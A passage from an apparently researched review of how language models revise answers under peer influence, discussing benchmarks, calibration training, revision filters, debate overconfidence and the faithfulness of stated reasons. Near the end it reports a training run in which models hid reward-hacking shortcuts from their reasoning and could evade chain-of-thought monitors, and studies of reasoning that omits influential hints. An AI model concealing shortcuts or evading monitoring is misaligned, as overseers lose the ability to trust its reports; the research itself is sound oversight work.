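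But a flat T2 score is weak evidence about how well models handle peers, because the largest part of T2 can give a model more points for following every consensus than for never changing its position. A larger model that defended its position more firmly could therefore lose points. Nano's high T2 score could mean either that it judges the analysts well or that it follows them readily. BenchForm, whose questions have right answers, found that larger models were better at following peers who were right and resisting peers who were wrong.

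T2 also varies little between models. Excluding Gemma-3N, which failed to complete the benchmark, T2 scores run from 51.3 to 60.1, a range of 8.8 points, compared with 44.9 for control. The average gain is 0.7 points in T2, about 8% of its range, and 6.1 points in control, about 14% of its range, so the two gains differ less relative to their ranges than in raw points.

T1, the rule-based tier for reflective updating, was higher in the larger model in only four of the nine pairs, with an average gain of 0.5 points. T3, the tier for explanations, was higher in eight pairs, with an average gain of 4.3. These results suggest that larger models write better explanations of what they believe and why they changed their beliefs, but the rule-based scores show no consistent improvement in how they change their confidence.

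Abtahi and colleagues come close to this version. They note that between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, T3 rose from 66.8 to 70.6 while T1 fell from 57.2 to 53.7, and they suggest that newer models can become more polished without monitoring themselves better. They call this a gap between articulation and calibration. "Calibration" is too strong a word, since the only part of T1 that measures it, the change in Brier score, has a weight of 10%. But their explanation about training fits this gap better than it fits a difference between evaluation and control, because training on people's preferences could well improve explanations without improving the revisions they describe.

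### Why small models rank high

The larger model had the higher main score in eight of the nine pairs, by between 0.4 and 6.3 points. The exception was Haiku, which scored 62.2 against 60.4 for the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 and also led on all three tiers.

The other examples that Abtahi and colleagues give are less convincing. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters beat Gemma 4 with 31 billion by 3.4 points, but those models are a generation apart. Gemini Flash-Lite beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.4 points. That difference is too small to interpret, because the paper prints two baseline scores for some models, and the two for Gemini 3 Flash differ by 0.6 points.

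A model's generation can matter more than its size. The older Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters scored 49.7 on MEDLEY-BENCH, while Qwen 3 with 8 billion scored 56.1. The older model's control score was also lower, at 44.0 compared with 67.7.

Haiku ranked first mostly because of its explanations. It was fifth on T1 and sixteenth on T2, but it led T3 with 78.9, more than four points ahead of the next model. The three tiers have equal weight in the formula, but T3 affects the ranking most because its scores vary far more. Among the models that completed the benchmark, T3 scores span 36.0 points, compared with 10.4 for T1 and 8.8 for T2. So although fixed rules determine about three quarters of the main score, the differences between models come largely from T3, where the judges matter most.

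Comparisons between companies are also less reliable because judges don't rate models from their own family, so a family that supplies a judge is rated by a different panel from the rest. If the Claude judge is stricter than the others, for example, Claude models benefit because it doesn't rate them. This doesn't affect the comparison between Haiku and Sonnet, which have the same judges.

The gap between those two also depends on the scoring version. In the paper, their average ability scores are 80.5 and 73.2. The page for the downloadable version of MEDLEY-BENCH lists 61.8 and 60.7, which reduces Haiku's lead from 7.3 points to 1.1.

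### Whether evaluation is every model's weakest ability

The claim about the weakest ability uses relative scores, calculated by subtracting a model's own average from each of its four scores. Subtracting the same number from all four doesn't change their order, so if evaluation is a model's weakest ability after the subtraction, it was also the weakest before.

Evaluation is the weakest ability in 30 of the 35 models. Haiku is an exception, with a score of 78.3 for evaluation and 74.5 for self-regulation. Its relative scores at the end of the paper have the same order, at −2.1 for evaluation and −5.9 for self-regulation. Sonnet is also an exception, with relative scores of −3.2 and −4.1. Going by the ordinary ability scores, the other three exceptions are GPT-OSS with 20 billion parameters, its safety-trained version, and Gemma-3N.

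Abtahi and colleagues also make a weaker claim, that evaluation is below the model's own average in every case, by between 2.1 and 11.2 points. This is nearly right. The relative scores in the paper match the ability scores if monitoring and self-regulation have two dimensions each, and control and evaluation have three each. With those weights, the calculation gives −2.1 for Haiku and −11.2 for Llama 4 Maverick, the two ends of the published range. For Gemma-3N, however, the average is

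(2 × 23.4 + 3 × 9.8 + 3 × 16.7 + 2 × 16.6) / 10 = 15.95

and its evaluation score of 16.7 is slightly above that.

Nearly every model scored low on evaluation, but that doesn't establish that models are bad at it. The judges may apply stricter criteria to evaluation, just as a physics exam can be harder than a history exam. Giving the same test to a group of people would help settle this. If they also scored lowest on evaluation, the criteria would be the likely cause.

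The MEDLEY-BENCH home page describes a universal gap between knowing and doing, in which models recognise good reasoning in others but fail to apply that standard to themselves. If evaluation stands for knowing and control for doing, the scores show the opposite pattern, with control higher than evaluation in every model except Gemma-3N. That doesn't prove that models do better than they know, because the two scores measure different things and can't be compared directly.

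### One general factor behind four abilities

The four abilities may not be distinct enough to compare with each other. Abtahi and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of scores that captures the most variation. The best mix, the common factor, captured 80% of the variation between models. Across individual responses, the best mix captured 63%, and the next two added 11% and 8%. Correlations between the four abilities ranged from 0.79 to 0.94, so a model that did well on evaluation almost always did well on control.

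MEDLEY-BENCH calls this shared element a general articulation factor. The name fits because the scores come from judges grading written text, but the factor could also reflect general competence or a single metacognitive ability. To separate style from the rest, researchers could rewrite a small model's explanations in a large model's style, keep every argument and confidence level the same, and have the judges grade both versions. If the rewritten version scored higher, the judges would be rewarding the writing.

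The relative scores are meant to remove the general factor and reveal what each model is specially good at. After the subtraction, the correlation between abilities fell from 0.88 to −0.32, and Abtahi et al. take this as confirmation that the general factor had masked real specialisation. But the subtraction alone would produce a figure like that. If four scores always add up to zero and vary equally, with variance v and average correlation r, then

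4v + 12rv = 0, so r = −1/3

The observed −0.32 is almost exactly this value. Four sets of random numbers would give about the same result.

Related models with similar profiles are better evidence of specialisation. Monitoring was the strongest ability on 75% of the problems for Haiku and 72% for Sonnet. GPT-5.4 and its Mini version both did best on control, though on only 42% and 53% of the problems. These profiles probably reflect something consistent about each family, but that could be a writing habit rather than an ability. For instance, a model that regularly credits each analyst by name might look good at monitoring.

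It is also unclear which of the ten dimensions belong to which ability. The paper counts intellectual courage (defending a position with evidence) towards control, logical grounding towards evaluation, and transparency towards self-regulation. Another description by the same team puts intellectual courage and transparency under evaluation and logical grounding under control. Intellectual courage and logical grounding therefore switch between evaluation and control, and the conclusion depends on comparing those two abilities.

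Moving a single dimension from one ability to another hardly changes the ranking of models, but it could change whether evaluation or control appears to gain more from size, because some of the differences between their gains are tiny. In the Qwen 3.5 pair, evaluation gained 6.2 points and control 5.9, so moving one dimension could easily reverse the order. In their framework for testing cognitive abilities, Burnell and colleagues warn that if a test doesn't isolate the ability it is meant to measure, its results may not reflect what the system can do.

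### More revision is not better revision

The five models that tried both kinds of private review revised 37% of the five claims per problem without the checklist and 96% with it.

The range of increases that Abtahi and colleagues give, 4 to 15 times, leaves out Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 1.4 times, and at least one other model must also have fallen short of 4. No model can revise more than 100% of its claims. If the other four had all increased at least fourfold, each would have started at 25% or less, and Sonnet would have started at about 71% at most. Their average starting point would then be no higher than

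(4 × 25 + 71) / 5 = 34%

which is below the reported 37%. The two averages imply an overall increase of 2.6 times.

The result shows that a model's rate of revision depends heavily on the instructions, so the rate is not a reliable sign of ability. A model that revises almost everything after the checklist is not being selective, and may be treating the request as an instruction to change something.

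*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), a study of revision by people and language models, supports this caution. People made few, targeted revisions that helped on both objective and subjective tasks, while language models did not improve under the same conditions. The study also cites earlier research in which how well people revised depended on their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, not on how much they revised. The step of revision that models did badly varied with the task and the model, which is another reason to doubt that all models share one bottleneck.

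MEDLEY-BENCH could measure the quality of revision directly by counting each model's beneficial and harmful revisions after the checklist on its 30 problems with known answers. These counts would be more informative than the share of claims revised, and comparing them within the nine pairs would better test whether size improves self-revision.

### What happens when the consensus is inverted

In the main benchmark, a model that moves towards the consensus may be responding to the analysts' arguments or to the majority view. To separate these explanations, Abtahi and colleagues inverted the consensus summary on the 30 known-answer problems for 11 of the models. They left the analysts' arguments unchanged, so the summary contradicted them. The inversion should have little effect on a model that relies on the arguments.

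In another condition, the models saw only the two analysts the selection program had ranked lowest. This condition used the 50 problems where scores varied most between models. The table gives the change in each model's score and the label Abtahi et al. gave its behaviour.

| Model | Inverted summary | Two weak analysts | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.2 | −2.7 | Argument-evaluator |
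| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.2 | −2.6 | Argument-evaluator |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | −1.5 | −2.7 | Argument-evaluator |
| GPT-5.4 | −1.4 | −5.8 | Argument consumer |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | −1.0 | −5.0 | Argument consumer |
| Qwen 3 (32 billion) | +0.6 | −3.2 | Independent |
| Qwen 3.5 (397 billion) | −1.0 | +2.6 | Independent |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | −3.0 | −3.0 | Counter-consensus |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +4.3 | +1.5 | Consensus-dependent |
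| Qwen 3 (8 billion) | +7.3 | +2.2 | Statistics-follower |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | +11.6 | +5.8 | Statistics-follower |

The main contrast is between argument-evaluators, whose scores barely changed when the summary was inverted, and statistics-followers, whose scores changed a lot. The 13-point difference between the two extremes, Mistral Small and GPT-4.1 Nano, is large, given that the main scores of 34 models span 12.8 points. The labels for models between them are hard to justify, because Haiku and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 have nearly the same figures but different labels. Abtahi et al. also say that, beyond the two main patterns, no model loses points in one condition and gains them in the other, but Qwen 3.5 did.

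Oddly, the statistics-followers did better with the inverted summary. Abtahi and colleagues suggest that the contradiction forced these models to reason independently. A simpler possibility is that the models kept following the summary, and inverting it sometimes made it right. The three judges had not confirmed the original consensus on 69 of the 150 claims in these problems, so a model that followed the inverted summary could have moved towards the right answer on many of those claims. Counting how often each model moved towards the inverted summary would distinguish these explanations.

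The number of analysts may have changed as well. According to the page for the downloadable version of MEDLEY-BENCH, the inverted stage uses six analysts, while the main benchmark uses eight. If the published experiment used the same numbers, the inverted summary was not the only difference between the conditions.

Abtahi et al. then looked for a measure from the ordinary benchmark that would predict how a model reacts to an inverted summary. Only one of the judges' ten dimensions was a significant predictor. It rates whether a model justifies its revisions by citing the analysts' arguments or by citing how many of them agree. Models that cited arguments tended to react less, with a rank correlation of −0.82 between this rating and the change in score (p = 0.002, or 0.020 after correcting for the ten dimensions tested).

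This could become an easy way to screen models for use in groups, but the evidence comes from only 11 models. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.95 to −0.43, so the true relationship could be very strong or only moderate. The correlation stayed between −0.75 and −0.93 when Abtahi et al. left out one model at a time, so no single model produced it. However, they deliberately chose models with different profiles, and a sample with many extreme cases tends to give a stronger correlation than a random one. Eight of the 11 models also come from three families, so they are not fully independent. A test on models chosen in advance, without regard to their profiles, would show whether the prediction holds.

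The effect of the inverted summary did not vary consistently with model size. In the Qwen 3 pair, the score changed by 7.3 points for the smaller model and 0.6 for the larger one, as we would expect if larger models depended less on the summary. In the Claude pair, however, it changed by 0.2 for Haiku and 4.3 for the larger Sonnet. The scores of GPT-5.4 and its Mini version changed by almost the same small amount, and the score of GPT-4.1 Nano, the smallest OpenAI model in the benchmark, changed about as little.

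## Whether prompting and training help

Developers can try to improve how a model revises its answers without switching to a larger one. They can train it to report its confidence, train it among peers, change its prompt, or add a filter that accepts or rejects revisions. Any of these can seem to work just by making the model more or less willing to change its answers. Its choice of which answers to change improves only if it corrects more wrong answers without giving up more right ones, or keeps more right answers without correcting fewer wrong ones.

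### Training a model to report its confidence

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1 Mini and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to state more informative confidence percentages. For each training question, they sampled many answers from the model, took the most common one and counted how often it came up. They checked how often answers with that level of agreement were right, and used that share as the confidence the model should state. For example, if 15 of 20 samples agree, and answers with that much agreement are right 60% of the time, the model learns to give that answer with about 60% confidence. After training, the model needs to answer only once, without repeated sampling.

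Before training, both models' stated confidence was mostly 85%, 90% or 95%. Training reduced GPT-4.1 Mini's calibration error by an average of 0.57 on new questions of the kinds it had trained on, and raised its AUROC by 0.17. Its accuracy hardly changed, so the higher AUROC doesn't come from the model making different mistakes. By comparison, going from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters raised AUROC by 0.13 for Shen's Qwen models on science questions.

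In the largest published improvement, GPT-4.1 Mini's calibration error on school mathematics fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. An overconfident model can have an error of 0.75 only if it gets at most a quarter of the questions right. GPT-4.1 Mini does far better than that when it writes out its working, so it probably had to answer immediately. The gain may be smaller for a model that can reason first.

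The improvement carried over to medical, legal and misconception questions, but was smaller. Steyvers and colleagues also asked the models which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. Training on one task, either stating percentages or making these comparisons, didn't reliably improve the other. Training on both together produced broader gains. If training had mainly given the models a better internal estimate of their own accuracy, training on either task should have improved both. Training seems to have partly taught them how to answer one type of question, so developers should train and test a model on the type they will use.

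This training gives a model better information for selecting answers, but the study didn't test whether the model revises more sensibly as a result. The method also shares the main weakness of repeated sampling: when a model makes the same mistake consistently, it appears to know the answer. In models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, Hu found that agreement between samples separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.71. In the one model where Hu tried more samples, going from 6 to 24 raised the AUROC only from 0.53 to 0.57.

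### Rewarding accurate self-assessment

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) describes training for a different goal, called faithful calibration. A model's stated confidence is faithful if it matches how consistently the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. A model that makes the same mistake in 95 of 100 samples and claims 95% confidence is perfectly faithful, so faithfulness doesn't identify which answers to change. The training also rewards accuracy and ordinary calibration to avoid losing either.

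The model writes several responses to each question and gives a confidence figure for every sentence. Training then makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely. The new step is that the model also predicts what share of its confidence figures are faithful. With P as the predicted share and F as the actual one, the quality of this self-assessment is

Z = 1 − (P − F)²

If a response's faithfulness score f is above the group's average f̄, its contribution to the training signal becomes

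(f − f̄) × (1 + Z)

Responses with below-average faithfulness don't get this bonus.

Suppose two responses are both 0.2 above average, and 80% of the figures in each are faithful. If the model predicts 80% for the first, Z is 1 and the contribution is 0.40. If it predicts 30% for the second, Z is 0.75 and the contribution is 0.35. Accurate self-assessment therefore earns a fairly small bonus. A model could also get a Z of at least 0.75 without any self-assessment by always predicting 50%.

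Even so, the bonus improved how well models express uncertainty by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning. The models trained on one dataset, and the benefits carried over to other tasks without reducing accuracy. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues also report that the models became better at predicting their own performance. The 63% figure does not measure whether models revise the right answers.

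### Training among peers

*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) introduces KAIROS, a benchmark that directly tests how models revise their answers. It is a simulated quiz with 3,000 multiple-choice questions on reasoning, knowledge, common sense and creativity. The model answers each question alone, then answers again after seeing four earlier rounds of the quiz and the current answers of three to six scripted peers.

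A program writes the peers' answers based on the model's own answer. Supporters repeat that answer. If it is right, opponents choose either the most or the least plausible wrong option. If it is wrong, they choose either another plausible wrong option or the right one.

The earlier rounds give each peer a record of how often it agreed with the model, from never to always. Song and colleagues call this agreement "trust" and treat it as a sign of reliability, although a peer that always agreed with the model was only as accurate as the model itself. A later version of the paper, *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), uses the better name "rapport".

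KAIROS has three measures besides accuracy. Utility is the share of wrong answers the model corrects, and resistance is the share of right answers it keeps. Together, they show how well it selects. The third is robustness:

robustness = (accuracy with peers − accuracy alone) / accuracy alone

Robustness can change even when the model's selection stays the same. Suppose a model keeps 80% of its right answers and corrects 30% of its wrong ones. If it gets 50% of the questions right alone, it will get 55% right with peers, a robustness of +10%. If it gets 80% right alone, it will get 70% right with peers, a robustness of −12.5%. The more accurate model looks more fragile because it has more right answers to lose.

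Rapport mostly made models more willing to follow their peers. When peers pushed an implausible wrong answer, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 kept 73.6% of its right answers if the peers had never agreed with it before, and 51.2% if they always had. Rapport had a smaller effect when peers offered the right answer, raising the share of wrong answers the model corrected from 67.1% to 72.5%.

Song and colleagues compared prompts with two kinds of training on five Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples that contain the right answer. In reinforcement learning, it tries several answers and training reinforces the better ones. The averages below come from the detailed results for each question set. The reinforcement learning rows are for the version that rewarded only correctness and left the reasoning unstructured.

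| Method | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with peers | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt or training | 55.0% | 51.2% | −3.8 |
| Prompt encouraging independence | 59.9% | 52.4% | −7.5 |
| Reflection after answering | 55.0% | 48.2% | −6.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 53.2% | 44.2% | −9.0 |
| Reinforcement learning without peers | 67.0% | 56.7% | −10.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with peers | 65.6% | 60.7% | −4.9 |

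Supervised fine-tuning made models more compliant. On average, it raised utility by 6.6 points but lowered resistance by 16.3. When peers gave the right answer, the small Llama model corrected 94.5% of its errors after this training, up from 44.1%. When peers supported a right answer, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model kept it 100% of the time, up from 81.0%. A model that had only learned to copy its peers would get the same results.

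Reinforcement learning improved selection, since utility rose while resistance stayed within a point of its original level. Part of the gain has nothing to do with peers, because accuracy when answering alone rose by more than 10 points. The trained models reason before they answer, whereas the standard prompt tells untrained models to give only an answer. The comparison between the two forms of reinforcement learning is the best evidence that practice with peers matters. Models trained without peers did slightly better when answering alone, but those trained with peers did 4 points better in the quiz.

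Song and colleagues say in their abstract that reinforcement learning made models less robust, but their appendix reports a slightly smaller average drop in accuracy for these models (7.3%) than for untrained ones (7.7%). The appendix relies on a summary table in which the untrained row for the 8-billion-parameter Llama repeats the results of the independence prompt. In the detailed results, accuracy falls by 6.9% of its starting level in untrained models and by 7.5% in models trained by reinforcement learning with peers. That difference is too small to show that this training makes models either more or less robust. After reinforcement learning without peers, accuracy falls by about 15%, so that method does make models less robust.

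The choice of training questions can also undo the benefit. When the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained only on questions it had initially got wrong, its accuracy was 73.0% alone and 52.2% with peers. With the full training set, the figures were 76.4% and 71.5%. In the restricted set, any peer that agrees with the model's initial answer is wrong, so the training probably taught the model to abandon its initial answer.

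### Prompts may work only in larger models

The independence prompt tells a model to trust its own judgement and examine its peers' answers critically. It raised average accuracy by about one point when models saw peers' answers and by 5 points when they worked alone, so robustness got worse. On hard mathematics problems, the small Qwen model's accuracy rose from 32.1% to 63.4% alone but fell from 36.6% to 34.2% with peers. Perhaps the prompt led the model to work through problems when it was alone but not when it could see other answers.

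Reflection had mixed effects, as it did in Qu and colleagues' experiment. It raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy with peers from 52.3% to 55.3% but lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's from 52.5% to 40.6%.

In the first version of KAIROS, size had no consistent effect among untrained models, although Song and colleagues concluded that larger models were more fragile. Accuracy fell by an average of 6.3% in the 3-billion-parameter models and 12.2% in the 14-billion-parameter one, but those averages combine untrained and trained models, and supervised fine-tuning was especially damaging to the largest Qwen model. In the untrained Qwen models, accuracy rose by 1.8% at 3 billion parameters but fell by 10.7% at 7 billion and 8.7% at 14 billion. In the untrained Llama models, accuracy fell slightly less at 8 billion parameters than at 3 billion.

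The later version, *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*, tested larger models and reached the opposite conclusion. It reports that larger models resist social influence better and benefit from prompts, while smaller ones need carefully designed reinforcement learning. Without a special prompt, accuracy fell by 5.65% in models of up to 32 billion parameters and by 3.64% in larger ones. With the independence prompt, accuracy fell by 11.25% in the smaller models and rose by 0.12% in the larger ones.

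This result isn't clear evidence of an advantage for larger models, because a model that ignored its peers completely would also have a robustness of about zero. Separate figures for utility and resistance would show whether the prompt helped larger models select better among their peers' answers or just made them ignore those answers.

### Filtering revisions by confidence

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add a filter that either accepts a revision or restores the original answer. The obvious rule is to block a revision if the model was confident in its first answer. Hu argues that such a filter is only as good as the model's self-assessment, since spotting a harmful revision requires recognising that the original answer was right. The best signals had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.89, and combining three of them did no better than using the best one.

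The equivalence depends on Hu counting every change from a wrong answer as beneficial, even if the new answer is also wrong. A filter that accepts only real corrections would also have to check whether the new answer is correct, which is harder.

How much does an imperfect filter help? In one of Hu's experiments, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model made 452 revisions on science questions, 333 of them harmful and 119 beneficial. Hu uses a standard model of imperfect detectors in which a filter with an AUROC of q catches this share of harmful revisions:

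share caught = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) / √2)

Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The filter accepts the same share of beneficial revisions. When q is 0.89, both shares are 81%. If we apply these shares to the 452 revisions and count every beneficial one as a real correction, we get the following results.

| Filter | Harmful revisions accepted | Beneficial revisions accepted | Change in right answers |
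|---|---|---|---|
| None | 333 | 119 | −214 |
| AUROC 0.64 | 133 | 71 | −62 |
| AUROC 0.89 | 64 | 96 | +32 |
| AUROC 0.96 | 36 | 106 | +70 |
| Perfect | 0 | 119 | +119 |
| Block every revision | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weakest filter prevents most of the damage, but blocking every revision would do better. The filter with an AUROC of 0.89 gains 32 right answers, about a quarter of what a perfect filter would gain. A stricter threshold helps when harmful revisions are this common. With the best threshold for this mix of revisions, the gain is about 48 right answers at an AUROC of 0.89 and only one at 0.64.

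Hu is right that filtering can't cleanly separate good revisions from bad ones, but a filter can still be useful if the model's self-knowledge is near the top of the measured range. Its usefulness also depends on what proportion of the revisions are good. The peers in Hu's study always disagreed with the model, so an accurate model had many chances to be misled and few to be corrected. Accepting more revisions would make sense in a group whose members are often right.

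Hu also tried to control revision by changing the model's internal activations. Hu found a direction in these activations that separates right answers from wrong ones, then shifted them along it while the model considered its peers' answers. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, moderate shifts changed the rates of harmful and beneficial revision by almost the same amount.

The smallest model in this test, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, was an exception. The strongest push cut its harmful revision from 96% to 33% and its beneficial revision from 98% to 68%. Hu dismisses this result because the push blocked many beneficial revisions, but if half the model's first answers were right and half were wrong, it would still end up with many more right answers than without the push. The effect didn't appear in the Llama model, and the same push increased harmful revision in a 32-billion-parameter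 Qwen model, so the method isn't dependable.

### Adding a stronger member to a group

A strong model may not correct the others in a group. Hu tested groups of models from different families over three rounds of revision and found that the groups answered less accurately than their best member did alone. On questions about common misconceptions, the groups scored 60% to 66%, while their best member scored 71% to 77%. On science questions, the groups scored 80% to 87% and their best member 86% to 90%.

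A shared mistake can win even against a fairly large number of right answers, and Hu uses a simple model to estimate when this happens. If agents adopt the most common answer, weighted by confidence, the right answer wins when the share of agents who start with it is above

p* = μr / (1 + μr)

Here μ is the share of wrong agents who chose the same wrong answer, and r is the average confidence of wrong agents divided by that of right ones. Hu measured averages of about 0.61 for μ and 0.95 for r, which puts the threshold at 37%. In a group of 100, for example, 40 right agents would outweigh the 37 who share one mistake. If only 35 are right, about 40 share one mistake, and the mistake spreads. One strong member can do little to stop this if the others count its answer as a single vote.

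Adding agents didn't help either, since groups of 24 settled on wrong answers about as often as groups of 6. When a minority had the right answer, the majority overruled it in 71% to 100% of cases, though each run had only about 5 to 21 such questions.

Hu then simulated giving every agent a filter. Without one, groups in which wrong agents outnumbered right ones by at least 4 to 1 always ended up confidently wrong. The failure rate was 98% with a filter at the bottom of the measured range of self-knowledge and 41% with one at the top. It fell to 5% or less only at an AUROC of about 0.96. The best available filter could prevent more than half of these failures if the simulation is realistic, but it would be a poor safeguard on its own.

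Changing what the model sees before it revises may work better. Wrong peers caused about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions when they were unanimous as when they were divided, so a developer can reduce the risk by not presenting several copies of one opinion as a consensus. This helps selection if the agreement was false, but hiding real agreement would remove useful evidence.

Hu also asked a model to state in advance what would justify changing its answer. About 37% of 76 harmful revisions broke the model's rule, which would make them easy to flag. The published figures don't include the number of beneficial revisions that also broke it, so the rule may flag revisions in general, not just harmful ones.

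## Deciding how far to trust what a model says about itself

When several models work together, three kinds of statement a model makes about its own answers matter most: "I am 90% sure", "I changed my answer because of this argument" and "the others did not influence me". Such a statement is informative only if the model makes it more often when it is true than when it is false. A user can check stated confidence against an answer key. The other two statements are about causes, so checking them requires running the model again without the argument or the other models' input.

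### "I am 90% sure"

A model's stated confidence is informative only if it is well calibrated and tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Of 100 answers given with 90% confidence, a well-calibrated model would usually get 84 to 96 right, so 75 right answers would be clear evidence of overconfidence.

A model that passes this test when it works alone may still fail it once another model argues back. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate six policy motions in pairs. Each side gave three speeches and privately estimated its chance of winning, from 0 to 100, after each one. Exactly one side wins a debate, so well-calibrated estimates should average 50%, whichever side wins. In 60 debates between different models, the average was 72.9% after the opening speeches, before either side had seen an opposing argument. It rose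 to 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% after the final speeches.

In three other versions, each model debated a copy of itself.

| Version | After opening speeches | After final speeches | Debates with both sides above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies, told the opponent was equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies, told the chance of winning was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |
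| Copies, with each side's figures shown to the other | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

Prasad and Nguyen call it logically impossible for both sides to have such a high chance of winning. That is slightly too strong, because each model gave its figure without seeing its opponent's latest speech, so both figures could have been justified. The averages are better evidence of miscalibration. A good speech can justify more confidence on one side, but across many debates, well-calibrated models' gains and losses in confidence should cancel out.

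The prompt told the models to think of their figures as bets in dollars, which need not equal probabilities. However, the models that learned their exact odds started at an average of 50.0%, so they probably treated the figures as probabilities. A more important limit is that the models had to defend an assigned side and predict whether they would win. Models trying to find the right answer together may behave differently.

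Asking the models to consider how their opponent could win slowed the growth in their confidence. The average still rose about 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%, and ended 20 points too high. Prasad and Nguyen found no link between overconfidence and model size, but with ten models from several developers, they could have detected only a strong one.

Their models date from 2025 or earlier, and the closest later studies used different set-ups. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect. Models that defended their answer did not become less confident after criticism, and those that changed their answer often became more confident in the new one. In 577 cases, debate still corrected a first speaker that had been wrong with more than 90% confidence. So a discussion can improve an answer even when the stated confidence is a poor guide to whether the answer improved.

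*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared judges who heard a single adviser with judges who heard a debate. With one adviser, the judges' average confidence rose from 57.4% to 73.4% while their accuracy fell. In one of the debate formats, confidence rose less, from 58.2% to 67.9%, and accuracy improved. Confidence can therefore rise after a conversation whether judgement gets better or worse, and a user has to measure confidence again after the discussion.

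### "I changed my answer because of this argument"

A model's statement that a peer's argument changed its answer is true if the model would have kept its answer without the argument. A well-written account of the change is weak evidence of that, because the model can see the whole discussion when it writes the account. A model that found the argument convincing and a model that followed the majority have both seen the same argument, so either can write the same sensible paragraph about it.

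If models cite the argument in 95% of the cases where it persuaded them and in 80% of the cases where they followed the majority, the citation is weak evidence of persuasion. A reader who thought the two explanations equally likely should raise the chance of persuasion only from 50% to 54%. A better-written explanation is stronger evidence only if it is harder to produce when the explanation is false.

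A model's stated confidence can differ even from its own notes. In Prasad and Nguyen's study, models wrote private notes explaining each confidence figure, and somewhat less than half of the notes contained a number. Where they did, the stated figure differed from the notes in 9.4% of cases in debates between different models and in 20.4% when the opponent could see the figure. The rate was already 17.6% when copies of the same model debated with private figures, so the opponent seeing the figure seems to explain little of the mismatch.

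Experiments with planted hints test a model's stated reasons more directly. The experimenter asks a question, then repeats it with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, its written reasoning should mention the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) used this test. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so detail does not indicate that an explanation is complete.

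Young repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to that answer 10,276 times in response to five kinds of written hint, and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. A single percentage therefore can't measure how honest a model's reasoning is in general.

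Model size explained little of the difference in rates between models, which ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The number of parameters a model uses at a time accounted for about 7% of the variation, and two models with 32 billion parameters differed by almost 25 percentage points.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies on ordinary test questions. For example, a model might answer yes to both "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?", with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

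Training can make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended) affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

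If those signs track the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 shortcuts by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number it didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the model to leave shortcuts unmentioned. This is still evidence from one small run.

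thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google's policy of not training directly against its monitoring programs, so that the reasoning remains useful for spotting misbehaviour. The same review concludes that Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but that the model can often get past such monitoring when it has a reason to, at some cost to its performance on hard tasks.

A user can check a model's stated reason for its behaviour by removing what it cites and seeing whether the behaviour changes. For example, if a model says a peer's argument changed its mind, the user can rerun the exchange without that argument and see whether the model still changes its answer.

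| What the model sees before it answers again | Switches to the peers' answer |
|---|---|
| The argument and the peers' votes | 80% |
| The votes only | 76% |
| The argument only | 18% |
| Neither | 10% |

The votes account for most of the switching, whatever the model writes about the argument. MEDLEY-BENCH used the same idea in its inverted summary. Such a test shows what usually causes a model to switch on questions of a given kind, but it can't prove what caused a particular reply.

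### "The others did not influence me"

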